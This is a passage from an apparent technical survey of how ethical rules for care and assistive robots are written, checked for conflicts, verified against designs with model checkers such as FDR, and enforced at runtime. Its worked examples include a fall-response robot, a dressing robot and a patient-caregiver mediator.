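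Calinescu and colleagues report a conflict for any alarm within three minutes of the fall. They describe R3's ban as three minutes long in the text but four in their table of rules, and neither length produces this result. A three-minute ban makes the rules impossible to obey only for alarms up to minute 1. A conflict for alarms up to minute 3 would require a five-minute ban. The researchers may have counted every alarm during the ban, even when the robot could still call in time after the ban ended. Such a delay matters in a real fire, but it breaks neither rule.

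If the alarm sounds up to two minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called, a refusal also blocks the call for the rest of the time R2 allows. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this, but R2 allows it to wait. One of Getir Yaman and colleagues' drone examples has the same order of events. When its battery is low, the drone must fly home within 60 seconds, but 13 seconds into that period another rule forbids it to fly home for five minutes. FDR finds a deadlock 47 seconds later, when the 60 seconds run out.

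### A person who cannot assent

An unconscious woman cannot assent, so R3 treats her as if she had refused. Calinescu and colleagues classify this as over-restriction, because calling for help in such a case is part of the robot's purpose. In LEGOS-SLEEC's notation, a panel could write that purpose as:

```
exists HumanOnFloor and (not humanAssents)
    while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
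```

R3 forbids this call, so no history satisfies both R3 and the purpose, and the software reports the fault. R3's ban ends after four minutes, so Calinescu and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that the robot can never call for an unresponsive person. If the panel had written "within 10 minutes" in the purpose, a call at minute 5 would satisfy it and the software would report nothing, even though R3 would still not require anyone to help the person.

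A concern describes this case better than a purpose does, because a purpose only has to be possible and the panel presumably wants the call to be certain. The concern is that an unresponsive person is on the floor and the robot does not call within four minutes. Either way, somebody on the panel has to think of the unconscious person before the software can find the fault.

The revised rule, R3′, uses a new measure, *userResponsive*. The robot asks "Are you okay?" and checks for a response. The revision also shortens the ban to remove the conflict with R2:

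| Person on the floor | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

R3′ helps a person who is silent but may not help one who is confused. If a woman with a head injury groans when the robot speaks to her, the software may count the groan as a response. R3′ then makes the robot wait a minute before it may call, and never requires it to call.

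### The price of a one-minute ban

R2 allows two minutes to call, so if the alarm sounds after the refusal, the robot has time to call once the one-minute ban ends. The rules can still conflict if the alarm sounds before the refusal. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at 12:00:00 and the robot has not called by 12:01:30, when it detects the woman on the floor and she refuses. R2 requires a call by 12:02:00, but R3′ forbids one until 12:02:30. Repeated detection can also cause a conflict, because each new refusal starts another ban.

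The shorter ban also weakens her refusal when there is no fire. After one minute, R3′ neither requires nor forbids a call, so a robot that calls an ambulance at minute 2 obeys every rule. A panel that cares about autonomy could write this concern:

```
exists HumanOnFloor and (not humanAssents) and userResponsive
    while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

R3 prevents this behaviour and R3′ allows it. The repair therefore removes most of the conflict but introduces an insufficiency, which the software can report only if the panel has written the concern down. R3′ lets a refusal lapse after a minute because that is the deadline for fire calls, which has nothing to do with how long a refusal should count. A panel might have good reasons to choose the same limit, for example that injured people often change their minds.

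The panel could keep the longer ban but make an explicit exception for fire, by adding a measure, *smokeAlarmOn*, and letting the ban begin only if no alarm is sounding. This handles an alarm that started before the fall, but not one that starts a minute after the refusal, because by then the robot has already read its measures and the ban has begun.

The panel could instead separate the two kinds of call. R2 would require a call to the fire service, and R3 would forbid only a call for medical help:

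| Repair | Alarm before the fall | Alarm after the refusal | How long the refusal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute ban | Can still conflict | No conflict | 1 minute |
| Four-minute ban, unless an alarm is sounding | No conflict if the alarm is still on | Conflict during the first 2 minutes | 4 minutes, except in a fire |
| Separate fire and medical calls | No conflict | No conflict | 4 minutes |

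Separate calls seem the best of these repairs, because the woman refused medical help but probably did not mean to refuse rescue from a fire. The robot should still tell the fire service that someone is on the floor. This discloses her fall, so the panel should explicitly approve it.

Calinescu and colleagues come close to adding a fire exception when they describe the software that would enforce R3′ on the robot, because they give a simultaneous smoke alarm priority over the ban. With that priority, the ban would not need to be shorter. But the priority is not in the text of R3′, so a patient or nurse who read only the rules would not know about it.

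### Results on nine systems

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including the ALMI robot, a dressing robot, a network of medical body sensors and a hospital triage robot. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand before the software checked them. The software took less than a minute per system on a laptop.

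| Fault | Genuine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

These figures add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The ALMI rules contained three situational conflicts and one genuine insufficiency.

A manual review had missed all the genuine faults that the software found, which is good evidence that the software helps. The situational conflicts would have been especially hard to spot, because each depended on two or three particular readings out of 20 to 33. The rule writers said they would rather have skipped the manual review, which would have saved them at least ten hours.

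The false alarms came from concerns that the writers had worded too broadly. Deciding which reports were false sometimes took a long discussion, for example about whether it is bad that patients can disconnect their health sensors. The software can show that the rules allow this, but whether they should is a question about autonomy, and a different panel might have classified the same report differently.

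Rule sets also tend to grow during repair. The writers added a rule in 60% of their repairs, refined one in 23%, deleted one in 10% and merged rules in 7%. New rules can create new conflicts, which is one reason checking takes several rounds.

The evaluation has two weaknesses. The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper, though they had no part in developing the method. The study also counted only the faults that the software found, so it gives no estimate of how many the software missed.

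Newer tools and guides build on these methods. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) works through the example of a dressing robot, from drafting its rules to checking its design. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) presents a tool for managing SLEEC rules in FRET, an existing program for writing formal requirements.

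### What the names leave out

Both methods treat the names of events and measures as unrelated labels. For example, a robot might have one rule that mutes its notifications when the battery is low and another that sends the user a warning. The robot clearly cannot do both at the same moment, but the software reports no conflict because the two measures have different names.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* tries to supply this missing knowledge. Its software prompts GPT-4 to identify which events exclude each other, which must happen before others, and which names mean the same thing. GPT-4 must generate a justification before each verdict, and the software discards answers that contradict one another. People review the remaining answers before they are added to the check.

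On the same nine systems, the model suggested 103 relations, and the reviewers accepted 53. Reviewing took between 4 and 30 minutes per system. The accepted relations exposed 13 new faults, all of which the reviewers judged relevant. Seven were redundancies and six were vacuous conflicts, a kind of fault the earlier check had not found. Five of the six were in the rules for the hospital triage robot. The earlier clean result was therefore correct only if the names were unrelated.

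Almost half of the suggestions were wrong, so human review was essential. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but some relations depend on the particular robot and home, so a model cannot work them out from the names of the events. For example, if one emergency number handles both fire and medical calls, and its operator sends an ambulance to every fire, the separate calls proposed for the ALMI robot are in practice the same call.

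FDR reports a conflict as a list of events and tocks, which few nurses or lawyers can read easily. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* uses a language model to explain such a list in plain words. The panel should keep the original list beside the explanation, because the explanation could leave out the detail that causes the conflict, such as a ten-second overlap.

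People still choose repairs mostly by hand. The rule writers in Feng and colleagues' study asked for suggested repairs, and a language model could easily produce some. But to remove the conflict between R2 and R3, the model might well propose the one-minute ban, and the software would accept it for every alarm that follows a refusal. A panel that wants to protect refusals should therefore write that concern down before it asks for repairs, and check every proposal against it.

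## Proving that a robot's design follows the rules

A robot can break rules even when they are consistent with each other. Its design may include a slow routine or let one task hold up another, and nobody will notice until someone falls and the robot responds too late. Researchers therefore check that the design follows the rules before the robot is used with patients. They use model checking, an automatic search through all the behaviours of a formal model.

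### From a diagram to a counterexample

Getir Yaman and colleagues check a design against one rule at a time, in four steps:

1. Engineers draw the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots. A diagram contains state machines, with boxes for what the robot is doing (idle, fetching, calling for help) and arrows for the events that move it from one box to another. Engineers can also specify delays and deadlines.
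2. A program translates the diagram into a process in tock-CSP, the same timed notation that gives the rules their meaning.
3. FDR, the program that searches pairs of rules for deadlocks, compares the design's process with the rule's process.
4. If the design allows something that the rule doesn't, FDR returns a counterexample, a list of the events that lead to the breach. The engineers change the design and run the check again.

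FDR compares the design's traces with those the rule allows. A trace lists events in order, including the tocks that mark time. FDR in effect ignores events that the rule doesn't mention, so a robot can play music or recharge its battery without failing a rule about falls. The design conforms if each of its traces then matches one that the rule allows.

Getir Yaman and colleagues check only rules whose events all appear in the design. If a rule's trigger is missing, the rule never applies. If its response is missing, the robot can never obey the rule, so checking it would be pointless. But a team should still record a missing response as a failure. Otherwise, a robot without a telephone could pass every check because somebody had removed the rule about calling for help.

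Calinescu and colleagues point out that once a design passes, existing tools can translate the RoboChart model into code. This gives programmers fewer chances to reintroduce faults by hand.

### Quantities the robot only reads

CSP has a standard comparison between processes, called refinement, which requires every trace of the design to also be a trace of the specification. Refinement works badly for measures, such as whether a person agrees to a call, because it treats each reading as an event like any other. The process for R3, the ALMI robot's fall rule, reads only the person's assent. A design that also read the room temperature, or took its readings in a different order, would fail even if it always called on time.

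Such a failure would be unfair because the rules restrict what the robot does but not how it finds things out. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies above a certain temperature. The robot doesn't need its own thermometer if it can get the temperature another way.

The adapted comparison therefore allows extra readings and readings in any order, but it requires the values to agree. Without that requirement, a robot that never called anyone could pass R3. If a woman agreed to a call and the robot didn't make it, FDR could match that behaviour to a trace in which she had refused. The requirement prevents this by limiting FDR to traces in which she gave the same answer.

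A rule's process runs forever, so FDR would report a fault whenever the robot finished its work and shut down. Getir Yaman and colleagues prevent this with a small adjustment, adding a process that does nothing after the design has ended.

### Fetching pasta during an emergency

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the check with a flawed design for the ALMI robot, whose engineers have accidentally let it finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool compares this design with R3, which allows four minutes for the call. One tock stands for one minute. The counterexample runs as follows:

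| Events in the trace | Tocks since the fall |
|---|---|
| Mealtime arrives; the user is not busy, so the robot tells them; a minute passes | – |
| The robot starts fetching ingredients | – |
| The robot detects a person on the floor | 0 |
| The robot keeps fetching | 3 |
| It abandons the ingredients | 3 |
| Two more minutes pass | 5 |
| The robot reads that the person assents, and calls | 5 |

Five one-minute tocks occur between the fall and the call, but R3 allows only four. Two events with five tocks between them are always more than four minutes apart, so rounding can't explain the breach.

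If the person had refused, R3 would not have required a call, and the same delay would have broken no rule. A laboratory test would therefore have missed the fault if the volunteer happened to refuse, or if the robot happened to be idle. The model checker tries both answers at every point in every task.

Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the engineers must revise the design so that a non-critical task cannot delay the response to a fall. In RoboChart, the engineers could add an arrow out of the "fetching" state that a fall triggers immediately. They could also give fall detection its own state machine, running alongside the one for cooking. If the robot is holding a jar, the four minutes must also include the time it takes to put the jar down.

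Shortening the delay is a weaker repair. Removing the two minutes after the robot abandons the ingredients would let it call after three tocks in this trace, so R3 would hold. But a counterexample shows only one bad run, and a longer errand could break the limit again. The engineers therefore need to repeat the whole check after any change.

### The dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues applied the method to a home dressing robot that also watches for falls and can call a support service. Two state machines in its RoboChart model matter for the rules. One handles dressing and moves between the idle, dressing and abandoned states. The other responds to falls and to requests to open the curtains.

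Five experts in fields including law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote 14 rules, and the researchers added seven to exercise other parts of the language. Consistency checks reduced the 21 rules to 16, of which five concerned things this design could do. The design satisfied four of the five. The paper sets out these four, including the one that failed:

| Rule | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
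| 1 | Finish dressing an underdressed user within two minutes, or sooner in a cold room | Holds |
| 2 | Open the curtains on request, unless the user is underdressed, unless they are highly distressed | Holds |
| 3 | Call support within a minute of a fall, unless the user does not assent, unless it is an emergency | Holds |
| 4 | If dressing is abandoned, agree within two minutes to try again; otherwise call support, unless the user does not assent | Fails |

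Checking these four rules took 863 seconds, or about 14 minutes, on a large server. The paper does not give the number of states in the model. Checking two rules for a simpler firefighting drone took 14 seconds, and the drone broke one of them. These times are short for work that a team does before a product goes on sale. However, Getir Yaman and colleagues warn that the number of states can grow too fast for FDR, which is not optimised for timed models. RoboChart supports alternatives including theorem proving and simulation.

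In the counterexample to Rule 4, the user falls and agrees to a call, which the design must complete within a minute. Meanwhile, a dressing session begins and the user abandons it. Rule 4 then allows two minutes for agreeing to try again, and its process blocks a support call during that time, so the design cannot wait the full two minutes and still complete the call on time.

A domain expert agreed that the one-minute deadline was too strict, so the solution was to relax it. This seems to be the wrong fix. In ordinary English, Rule 4 doesn't forbid a call about a fall. The ban arises because both rules use the same event, *SupportCalled*, for calls about falls and calls about dressing. With separate events, the design could keep its faster response. Rule 3 also has a one-minute limit, so a slower design might break that rule instead.

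The counterexample also shows a problem that no rule covers. Dressing starts after the fall, so nothing in the model stops the robot from trying to dress someone lying on the floor.

Rule 3 is one of the three rules that hold, but as written it requires nothing in an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that it requires assent only when there is no emergency. Their language uses the last-exception reading, however, and the emergency exception has no response of its own. A robot that never called support for an unconscious user could therefore satisfy the rule. Ending the rule with "unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minute" would prevent this.

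Rule 2 protects an underdressed user only when someone asks for the curtains to be opened. The paper describes the robot as also opening the curtains after a fall, and mentions no check on whether the user is dressed. The woman on the bathroom floor could therefore be in full view of the street even though the robot followed every curtain rule.

The description also has the robot refuse a request if the user is highly distressed, but Rule 2 requires it to open the curtains. FDR checked the diagram, not the description, so the wording may just be imprecise. Still, a nurse who approved the design from the description would have approved something different from what FDR verified.

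### Checking what an agent chooses

RoboChart suits a robot whose responses engineers can diagram in advance, but a robot that compares plans as it operates needs another approach. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assign this choice to a rational agent, a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. The agent uses the ethical policy described earlier to rank the planning software's options.

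The main tool for checking such agents is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It explores all the ways the agent's program can run, as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains, whereas most model checkers examine a separate model of a system. This means nobody has to trust that a model matches the code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that the check doesn't slow the robot down because it happens before the robot goes into use.

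The central property is that the agent selects a plan that breaks a principle only if all the other available plans are worse. Because two plans can tie, the property should require the other plans to be "no better" instead of "worse". Suppose a robot has three plans for the woman who refuses a call, and three principles that each plan might break. Each plan can break any of 2³ = 8 combinations of principles, which gives 8³ = 512 cases across the three plans. A full check has to cover all of them, including cases that no designer would think to test.

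Proving this property shows that the agent obeys its policy, but not that the policy is good. An agent that obeyed a reversed ranking would also pass. Dennis and colleagues also claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner wrongly labels "wait" as safe for a woman with a broken hip, the agent may choose to wait, and the proof still holds. Fisher made the same distinction in a 2015 talk, saying that verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, but not what it actually does.

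The approach also requires designers to keep important decisions out of components that are hard to check. Dennis and Fisher describe planning and learning as inherently hard to verify, so they placed a checkable agent above the planner. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends more generally that symbolic, checkable components make a system's executive decisions.

AJPF checks the real program, but the property above covers which plan the agent picks, not how soon it acts. RoboChart's translation includes deadlines, although the proof applies to a design that still has to be programmed. An emergency protocol needs both kinds of evidence if an agent decides whether to call and a timed routine then makes the call.

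### The Care-O-bot and the open fridge

An earlier project checked the Care-O-bot, a home assistant that people had already used in experiments. The mobile robot, which has an arm and a tray, worked in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary suburban house with more than 50 sensors. It used 31 default rules to decide what to do, covering tasks such as answering the door and reminding someone to take medicine.

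Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, rewrote these rules in Brahms, a language for modelling people and machines that work together. Software then translated the model for a model checker called SPIN. They checked four properties:

- If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the person sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
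- If someone has sat on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet asked whether they want to watch television, it eventually comes over and asks.
- At 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that medicine is due.

The results depend on what the simulated person can do, so Webster and colleagues used four versions. For the later ones, they drew on the sensor log of a person who had lived in the house for about four and a half days. All four properties held in every version:

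| Version of the person | Largest number of states | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among six options each hour | 576,317 | 10–18 seconds |
| Repeats 21 hours of the log exactly | 114,501 | 3–8 seconds |
| Chooses among 26 activities | 1,300,161 | 104–111 seconds |
| Chooses among 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4,587,998 | 848–872 seconds |

The properties are fairly weak. Webster and colleagues describe the last one as proof that the robot always reminds the person at 5 p.m., but its formula is *□(time = 5pm → ◇B(medicineDue))*, where □ means "at every moment", ◇ means "now or later" and *B* means "the robot believes". The formula requires only that the robot believe, at 5 p.m. or some later time, that the medicine is due. It doesn't require a spoken reminder or set a deadline. The team would need a stronger property for a medicine that someone must take on time.

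Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, got very different results from the same rule database. They translated the rules by hand for another model checker, NuSMV, and let the sensors change at any moment. Unlike the first Brahms model, theirs included each behaviour's priority and stopped some behaviours if a more important one became due.

This model had only 130,593 states, and each of its seven properties took between 6 and 12 seconds to check. Three held and four failed. The robot might never reach the kitchen after someone sent it there, because the doorbell could ring first or interrupt it on the way. Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the properties that had held in the first Brahms model, which assumed that the doorbell never rang and that only one behaviour could become due at a time.

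The failures arise in an extreme environment where a more important event can always intervene. No real house stays like that for long, so the failures don't mean that the robot usually ignored people. But they reveal interactions worth fixing. When the robot announces that the fridge is open, it also clears its goals of going to the sofa, the table or its charger, so it may forget a request. Few patients or nurses would want an open fridge to interrupt a medicine reminder, but this can happen because the fridge alert has priority 60, while the reminder has priority 50 and can be interrupted.

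Neither Care-O-bot model would be enough for a fall protocol. Dixon and colleagues left out delays of a minute or less to keep the model small, and represented an hour in steps of 15 minutes, which are too coarse to capture a four-minute limit.

### What has followed

Later work has focused more on modelling people and uncertainty. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) criticises most formal verification in robotics for concentrating on the machine's internal structure, because robots that work with people also need models of the interaction. Statistical model checking runs many random simulations of such a model and estimates how often a property holds. It can handle larger and more realistic models than an exhaustive search can, but it may miss a rare failure that such a search would find.

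Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, returned to robot-assisted dressing and started from its hazards. They used FRET, NASA's tool for writing precise requirements, to turn 146 requirements in ordinary English into 117 distinct formal ones. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing robot.

Much of that discussion concerned vague words. "Timely" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement and "within 5 ticks" in another. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert based these numbers on experience with laboratory dressing experiments. A reader can now challenge 0.9 directly, which was impossible with "high". The paper formalises the requirements but does not prove that any robot meets them.

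### What a proof does not cover

Even if the ALMI team repairs its design and FDR finds no trace that breaks R3, three kinds of failure can still leave someone on the floor or cause the robot to override their refusal.

If the robot misses the fall, for example because its camera system mistakes a woman under a blanket for a pile of laundry, R3 never takes effect. A slow detector delays R3. If it takes two minutes to recognise the fall, a call four minutes later comes six minutes after she fell.

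The robot may also mishear her. If she says "don't call anyone" and the speech recogniser registers only "call", the software sets *humanAssents* to true. The robot then calls, as R3 requires when someone agrees. FDR cannot detect the error because it compares only the recorded answer with the rule.

The ALMI robot uses machine learning to see, recognise speech and judge whether a person is responsive. The formal model reduces the output of each task to a value such as "yes" or "no", and the check covers both values. The team can therefore replace the speech recogniser without redoing the proof, provided the new one supplies the same kind of value. But the proof gives no evidence that the value is correct. If a learned component also chooses the robot's actions, the RoboChart model may no longer describe the robot's behaviour at all.

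Conformance checking can find serious faults in a robot's decisions. The flawed ALMI design would fail in the same way each time someone fell during a long errand, and better cameras would not help. Fall detection may be harder to verify than the decisions that follow, and a system that misses falls is useless however well its software behaves afterwards. Sensors and decisions therefore both need checking, with separate evidence for each, even when one is known to be weak.

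### How a detection rate limits the guarantee

A short calculation shows how much the sensors matter. Assume that the proof guarantees a timely call after every detected fall if the robot registers the person's agreement. Assume also that the robot detects 90% of falls. This figure borrows the threshold that Chakraborty and colleagues set for collisions, and it is not a measured rate for falls. Even if everything else works, the chance of a timely call after a fall is:

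*0.90 × 1 = 0.90*

If the robot has a 90% chance of detecting each fall, independent of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of ten falls is *1 − 0.90¹⁰*, or about 65%.

Now suppose it correctly registers agreement in 95% of the cases it detects, and the telephone then works 99% of the time. The chance of a timely call falls to 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 85%. The proof can't raise this figure because it already assumes that the software makes no mistakes.

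A team can use the same arithmetic to decide where to spend its money. Considering only detection again, suppose the robot detects 90% of falls and its unverified software responds in time to 98% of those. It would then respond in time to 88.2% of all falls. Removing all the software's faults would add 1.8 percentage points, while raising detection to 95% would add 4.9. But fixing the software would add more than improving detection if the software had a fault like ALMI's and the robot spent half the day on errands.

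A high average detection rate can also hide which users are at greatest risk. Suppose that a fifth of falls happen in the bathroom, where the user has taken off the smartwatch and the robot keeps its camera off for privacy. If the robot detects half of the bathroom falls and all of the others, its overall rate is still *0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90*, but a user who falls in the bathroom has only an even chance of getting help. Manufacturers should therefore report detection rates by room and by type of fall.

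### Adding evidence about the real machine

Probabilistic model checking can do this arithmetic for a complete design. Engineers assign probabilities to events such as a missed fall, and the checker calculates the chance that a property holds. The result is only as reliable as those probabilities, so if the detection rate is a guess, the result is too. FRET can already express probabilistic requirements, and Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to their rule language.

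Simulation and physical trials can supply better numbers and expose mistakes in the model. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human-Robot Teams* (2016) combines model checking with simulation-based testing and experiments, for a task in which a robot hands objects to a person. If the methods give conflicting results, at least one of them is wrong. Webster and colleagues suggest a similar test for the Care-O-bot, in which a team could observe the real robot during the 21 hours that the log covers and check whether the four properties held. If they did not, the model would need redesigning.

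Trials can also support a claim about how reliably a robot detects falls. If a robot detected only 90% of falls, it would have less than a 5% chance of detecting 29 in a row (0.90²⁹ ≈ 0.047). So if a team stages 29 falls and the robot detects them all, the team has reasonable evidence that the robot's detection rate is above 90%. To show a rate above 99%, the robot would have to detect 299 staged falls without a miss. But these figures apply only to falls like the staged ones. Volunteers who drop onto a mat may be easier to detect than a frail person who slides slowly off a chair.

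The cheapest improvement is to state the assumptions next to the proof. Webster and colleagues do this when they write that they assume "complete sensor accuracy". For a fall rule, a more useful version would be:

*fall detected within 30 seconds ∧ answer heard correctly ∧ telephone working → call within 4½ minutes of any fall after which the person agrees*

A hospital can test each condition on the left in its own rooms. If the telephone signal is poor in the basement, the guarantee does not apply there, so the staff can install a repeater or keep the robot upstairs.

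## Enforcing the rules while the robot runs, and learning from accidents

Engineers check a design before the robot works with patients, so the check cannot catch code that differs from the design or later changes to the rules. Runtime enforcement uses software to monitor the robot while it runs and change its actions when a rule requires it. If the robot still fails someone, investigators need a record of what it sensed and decided.

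### How SLEEC@run.time works

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, the software that enforces the nine rules for the robot in the diabetes rehabilitation centre. It runs beside the robot's own program in a repeating loop with three parts:

- The **monitor** reads the sensors and turns the readings into conditions that are true or false. For example, a temperature of 26°C or more makes "the room is too warm" true.
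- The **enforcer** passes these conditions to an executable model of the rules, which works out what the robot must do.
- The **executor** turns each obligation into tasks and hands them to the robot's behaviour manager, the component that schedules its work. These tasks override any the robot had already planned.

The rule model is an abstract state machine, which describes a system as a set of values and the steps that update them. Before the robot starts work, engineers run the model on random inputs, look for rules that can never apply, and check statements that must always hold, such as that the robot never has to open and close the door at the same time. The enforcer then runs the same model, so programmers don't have to translate the checked rules into code.

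An administrator can also upload a new rule model while the robot is working, without changing its main program. This would be useful when a patient changes her mind about how the robot should wake her for lunch. But the team needs to repeat its check for every new version, because the earlier check only covers the old rules.

### Three regions of states

The researchers divide the robot's ethically relevant states into three regions. In the ethics-respectful region, no rule's condition is met, assuming the rules cover every principle that matters. In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule's condition is met, but the robot can return to the respectful region by carrying out its obligations. In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it cannot return to the respectful region. A robot can end up there because it has no rules, its rules miss something,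 or it fails to carry out an obligation.

The "critical" region includes routine situations. For example, the robot enters it when a patient rests between two exercises, because a rule then requires the robot to show the next exercise.

A more serious problem is that the enforcer cannot distinguish the respectful region from a gap in its rules, since no rule applies in either case. If nobody has written a rule about falls, a robot can roll past a woman on the floor without triggering any rule. The regions therefore help describe what enforcement should achieve, but the software cannot use them to detect a missing rule.

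### Rule S2 during a training session

Rule S2 applies during training and has three exceptions, each of which counts only if the earlier ones hold:

| Situation | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| The patient has stopped after doing all the repetitions | Show the next exercise after a one-minute rest |
| The patient has stopped early | Encourage the patient |
| The robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask on its screen how the patient wants to continue |
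| The patient also has a physical problem caused by the exercises | Say that the session is suspended, and alert a nurse |

Suppose a patient is due to do ten leg raises and stops after six. The enforcement loop then runs as follows:

1. The robot's camera has counted six repetitions. The monitor sets "exercising" to false and "fewer repetitions than expected" to true.
2. The enforcer notices that the conditions have changed and runs one step of the rule model.
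3. The model finds that it is training time, the patient is not exercising and the count is low. The robot has not yet encouraged her, so the model selects "encourage".
4. The executor turns "encourage" into a task, such as speaking a sentence. The behaviour manager switches to this task once the robot is in a stable state in which changing its behaviour is safe.
5. If the patient starts again, S2 no longer applies.

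If she doesn't start again, then in the next step of the model the robot asks whether she wants to rest, stop or continue, because it has already encouraged her. If she says her knee hurts, the last exception applies and a nurse comes.

Now suppose she stops after six leg raises because she has fainted. The researchers leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program rather than the rules. But she is not exercising and her count is low, so S2 still applies and the model selects "encourage". If the main program has planned to call for help, the encouragement could override the call.

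A team could prevent this by exempting emergency tasks from being overridden. However, the main program alone would then decide when to call, and a patient's refusal would count only if a programmer had provided for it. Adding an emergency rule to the set would keep the decision in rules that a nurse or patient can read. This seems better for a robot that has to weigh a refusal against a danger, with a simple emergency routine in the main program in case the enforcement software fails.

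### What the tests measured

The four academics who reviewed the nine rules had all published research on SLEEC rules and worked in areas related to computer science. One proposed adding a rule that if a patient complains of tiredness while exercising, the robot encourages them unless they prefer to exercise in silence. The reviewers were qualified to spot a badly formed rule, but no nurse or patient took part in these interviews.

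To test the software, the researchers generated 750 cases with random conditions and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. SLEEC@run.time selected the expected obligations every time. This is good evidence that the researchers translated the rules correctly, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same reading of the rules. For example, a patient who is awake and at risk of low blood sugar gets only a reminder under rule S5, and this counts as correct in the test.

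The tests also bypassed the hardest parts of a robot's work, sensing and acting. They ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, but software simulated its sensors and actions. The enforcement software ran on a workstation connected to the robot by Wi-Fi.

| Part of the delay | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loop, from changed condition to obligation | 76.1 ms | 104 ms |
| Enforcer, including the rule model | 43.6 ms | 297 ms |
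| Rule model alone | 1.68 ms | 64 ms |

The enforcer's longest time exceeds the whole loop's because the researchers timed the whole loop only when the robot received an obligation, and many of the enforcer's runs produced none. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for an emergency call with a four-minute limit.

Larger rule sets take longer. The researchers built 110 artificial sets with up to 60 rules and 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. Doubling the number of clauses roughly quadrupled the rule model's time. For a set about the size of the largest they found in earlier work, with 39 rules, the model averaged only 15 ms.

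Finally, the researchers connected the software to ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics, and tried S2. The robot showed exercises and asked for input when the rule required it, but the prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it cannot enforce S2's one-minute rest or the deadlines in an emergency protocol.

Casadei and colleagues build the rules into the robot's tasks instead of using a separate enforcer. Each task has a default version and a variant for each exception, and the robot runs whichever version matches the current situation. The ethical response is then part of the task, so it doesn't have to displace one already planned. But a programmer must write another variant for each new response. Their short paper describes the design and reports no tests.

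### A governor that watches people

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed an earlier kind of enforcer, the ethical governor, to stop an autonomous weapon from firing when the laws of war forbade it. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) adapted it for people with early Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen the face into a blank expression, which caregivers may misread as indifference. A robot would sit in on therapy sessions and intervene if the relationship threatened anyone's dignity.

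The governor has six rules, which it checks with microphones, a pressure sensor in the patient's seat and other sensors:

| The robot intervenes if | How it detects this |
|---|---|
| The patient yells | The voice stays well above the patient's own average, measured in the first few minutes |
| The patient swears repeatedly | Speech recognition and a count of offensive words |
| The patient interrupts | The patient talks over the caregiver, not counting sounds like "uh-huh" |
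| The patient withdraws | A long silence |
| The patient leaves early | An empty seat for longer than a set time |
| Either person is at risk | A list of dangers based on the patient's medical history |

The robot's interventions are mild. It turns its head, makes a gesture and says something like "Let's calm down now." If there is a danger, it tells both people to stop. When several rules apply, safety comes first. The robot also drops any intervention that has already failed in the session. Dennis and Fisher point out that a governor like this has more time to reason than one that must prevent a collision, and that it acts only when an ethical rule triggers it.

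An occupational therapy expert reviewed the rules before Shim and Arkin settled on this version. The expert asked that safety take priority and that the wording not blame patients. For a 2017 study, the researchers put the governor on a humanoid robot and filmed its interventions. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they then interviewed people aged 60 or over about the videos. The interviews could show whether the interventions seemed appropriate, but not whether they improved a real relationship.

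The review *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) notes that the robot always addressed the patient in the videos, and that participants' feedback suggested this might not be the best approach. The 2015 rules already had this fault. All five rules other than the safety rule respond only to what the patient does, even though the project began with the problem of caregivers misreading patients. A caregiver could shout at a patient for an hour without the shouting itself triggering any of the five.

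Another problem with the rule about leaving early is that the robot asks patients who get up to come back, when they may be refusing the rest of the session. Asking once fits what most groups in Zhong and Schmiedel's nursing-home study wanted, but the governor should then let the patient go.

In later work from the same laboratory, *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Pettinati and Arkin pay more attention to the caregiver's role. They model problems in the relationship itself and choose an intervention to suit them.

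### The ethical black box

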